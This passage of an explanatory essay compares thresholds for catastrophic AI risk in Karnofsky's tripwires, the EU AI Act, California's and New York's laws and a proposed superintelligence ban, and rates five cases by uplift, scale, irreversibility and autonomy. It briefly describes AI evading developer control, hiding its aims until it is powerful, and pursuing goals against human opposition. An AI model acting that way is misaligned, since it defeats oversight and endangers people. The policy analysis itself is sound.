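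He also allows for society's response. AI might make fraud much easier, but after the first incidents banks would invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI. An ability qualifies only if the damage could be very high despite such countermeasures. This works as a practical test of irreversibility, since it excludes harms that people can observe and then control.

The method led him to six candidates. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes with moderate resources. Two involve cyberattacks, one involves much cheaper persuasion, and one is the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research. The list does not include nuclear weapons. It also has no separate tripwire for an AI that seeks power, partly because he prefers abilities comparable to human experts' and treats faster AI research as an early sign of several other dangers.

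His most useful proposal is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. One example would test whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still not enable a real attack, but no better test would be left to settle the matter, so he thinks developers should then assume the danger is real. A drawback is that the results can be out of date when they appear. The laboratory trial with 153 novices resembles a limit eval, and newer models had overtaken those it tested by the time its results came out.

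### Systemic risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The effect can include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

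The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds six characteristics that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with the model's number of users, develop faster than people can respond, set off further harms, be difficult or impossible to reverse, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate damage. A risk doesn't need all six. Developers must always assess the same four dangers that appear in OpenAI's legal document.

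Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code is the only one of these tests that fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk well, because it covers harms that build on each other and has no minimum number of deaths. This breadth also makes it vague, since "significant impact" could describe anything from a distorted election to the end of civilisation, and competent lawyers could disagree about most cases in between.

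### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

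This definition covers both uplift and autonomy. It sets a baseline by excluding information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an AI error in an official nuclear programme would generally fall outside it.

The words "single incident" also exclude harm that is spread over many incidents or builds up gradually. If a model contributed to 40 deaths in each of 100 separate incidents, 4,000 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. A gradual loss of human control over the economy wouldn't meet it either. But companies and courts get a rule they can apply. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't ban models that pose a catastrophic risk.

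New York's RAISE Act originally set a different threshold. The version legislators passed in June 2025 concerned "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The change in threshold had little to do with evidence about AI. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to follow two sets of definitions.

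### A proposed ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Its threshold would depend on what a system is or can do, whereas California's depends on the harm a model might contribute to.

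That suits a danger that may give no second chance, since a regulator wouldn't have to predict how many people a superintelligent system would kill. Choosing the precursors is difficult, because a trait that appears early leaves time to act but may also describe harmless software. The magazine Reason has argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. That ban is closer to Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing research thresholds, though the companies respond to those with safeguards or a temporary halt.

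### Thresholds far below extinction

| Test | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| Karnofsky's tripwires | No figure | $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on likelihood |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19, which killed roughly 7–13 million | Comparable to COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars |
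| A common definition of global catastrophe | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion |
| Extinction | 8.2 billion deaths | Everything |

California's threshold is about 50 people, or one in 160 million worldwide. Anthropic's is based on the death toll of COVID-19. If that was 10 million, Anthropic's threshold is 200,000 times higher than California's, and extinction would be about 800 times worse than that in deaths alone. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes existential threats, but a model can cross any of the company's thresholds without posing one.

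Low thresholds make sense as an early warning if the ability to cause a small disaster usually appears before the ability to cause a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest number of deaths a model could help cause grows tenfold each year. A rule that applied at 50 deaths would give about eight years' notice of a danger to everyone, while one that applied at 10 million would give about three. People could use that time to test safeguards and learn from smaller failures.

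Many safeguards also work at the start of a disaster, before anyone knows how large it will be. Checking who uses a model's strongest biological abilities could stop an attacker whether the attack would have killed 60 people or 60 million. A rule that required proof of an existential threat before acting would stop neither attack, and the proof might never come in time.

The early-warning argument is weaker for autonomous AI, because a system that hid its aims until it was powerful might not cause a 50-death incident before a catastrophe. Low thresholds can also direct effort towards the wrong stage of a catastrophe. A company trying to avoid incidents of that size has good reason to block attackers, but little reason to care whether remote communities would survive a pandemic or whether survivors could grow food. Those defences matter mainly in the final stage, and they are usually a government's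 job.

The right threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Publishing a safety plan takes little effort, so California can reasonably require it for harms far below the existential level. The possibility of 50 deaths wouldn't justify giving up a technology's benefits for decades, since many ordinary industries carry risks of that size. The low thresholds are therefore a sensible basis for testing and reporting, but people misread them if they take a model that has crossed one as a proven threat to humanity's survival, or a model below all of them as safe in every respect.

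### Five cases

The published tests handle some cases better than others. A chatbot that repeats a textbook falls outside California's definition and reaches only the lowest of OpenAI's weapons tiers. AI that greatly helps someone towards making a pandemic pathogen crosses almost every threshold. A nuclear war could kill billions of people, but the tests mostly don't cover AI in an official nuclear programme, because company tests focus on customers and California exempts lawful federal activity.

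In the table below, irreversibility covers both the harm and the spread of the capability. The ratings for the official nuclear programme apply to a state that already has weapons and keeps people in charge of launching them. The last row assumes a system much more capable than the agents in the 2026 incidents, one that can pursue its own aims against human opposition.

| Case | Uplift | Scale | Irreversibility | Autonomy | Role in an existential catastrophe |
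|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Very little from adding more today | No existential harm by itself | Its spread is practically permanent, but does no lasting harm by itself | None | Past risk factor; now mostly background |
| A chatbot giving textbook help | Little beyond search and books | Adds little to what attackers could already do | A company can withdraw the service, but not published copies of the model | None | Minor acceleration |
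| AI in an official nuclear programme | Mostly acceleration, since the state already has weapons | Billions of deaths possible; extinction unlikely | The state can remove the software, but nobody can undo a war | Low while people control launches | Risk factor |
| AI giving large uplift towards a pandemic pathogen | High, especially if many more people could succeed | Millions of deaths or more; extinction unsettled | High if the model is open-weight; humanity would probably recover from most pandemics | Not needed, because a person attacks | Serious risk factor; the pathogen is the direct cause |
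| An AI system able to act alone | Not needed, because there may be no human attacker | Potentially existential if it can defeat resistance and carry on without people | High if people can't shut it down or regain control | High | Possible direct cause |
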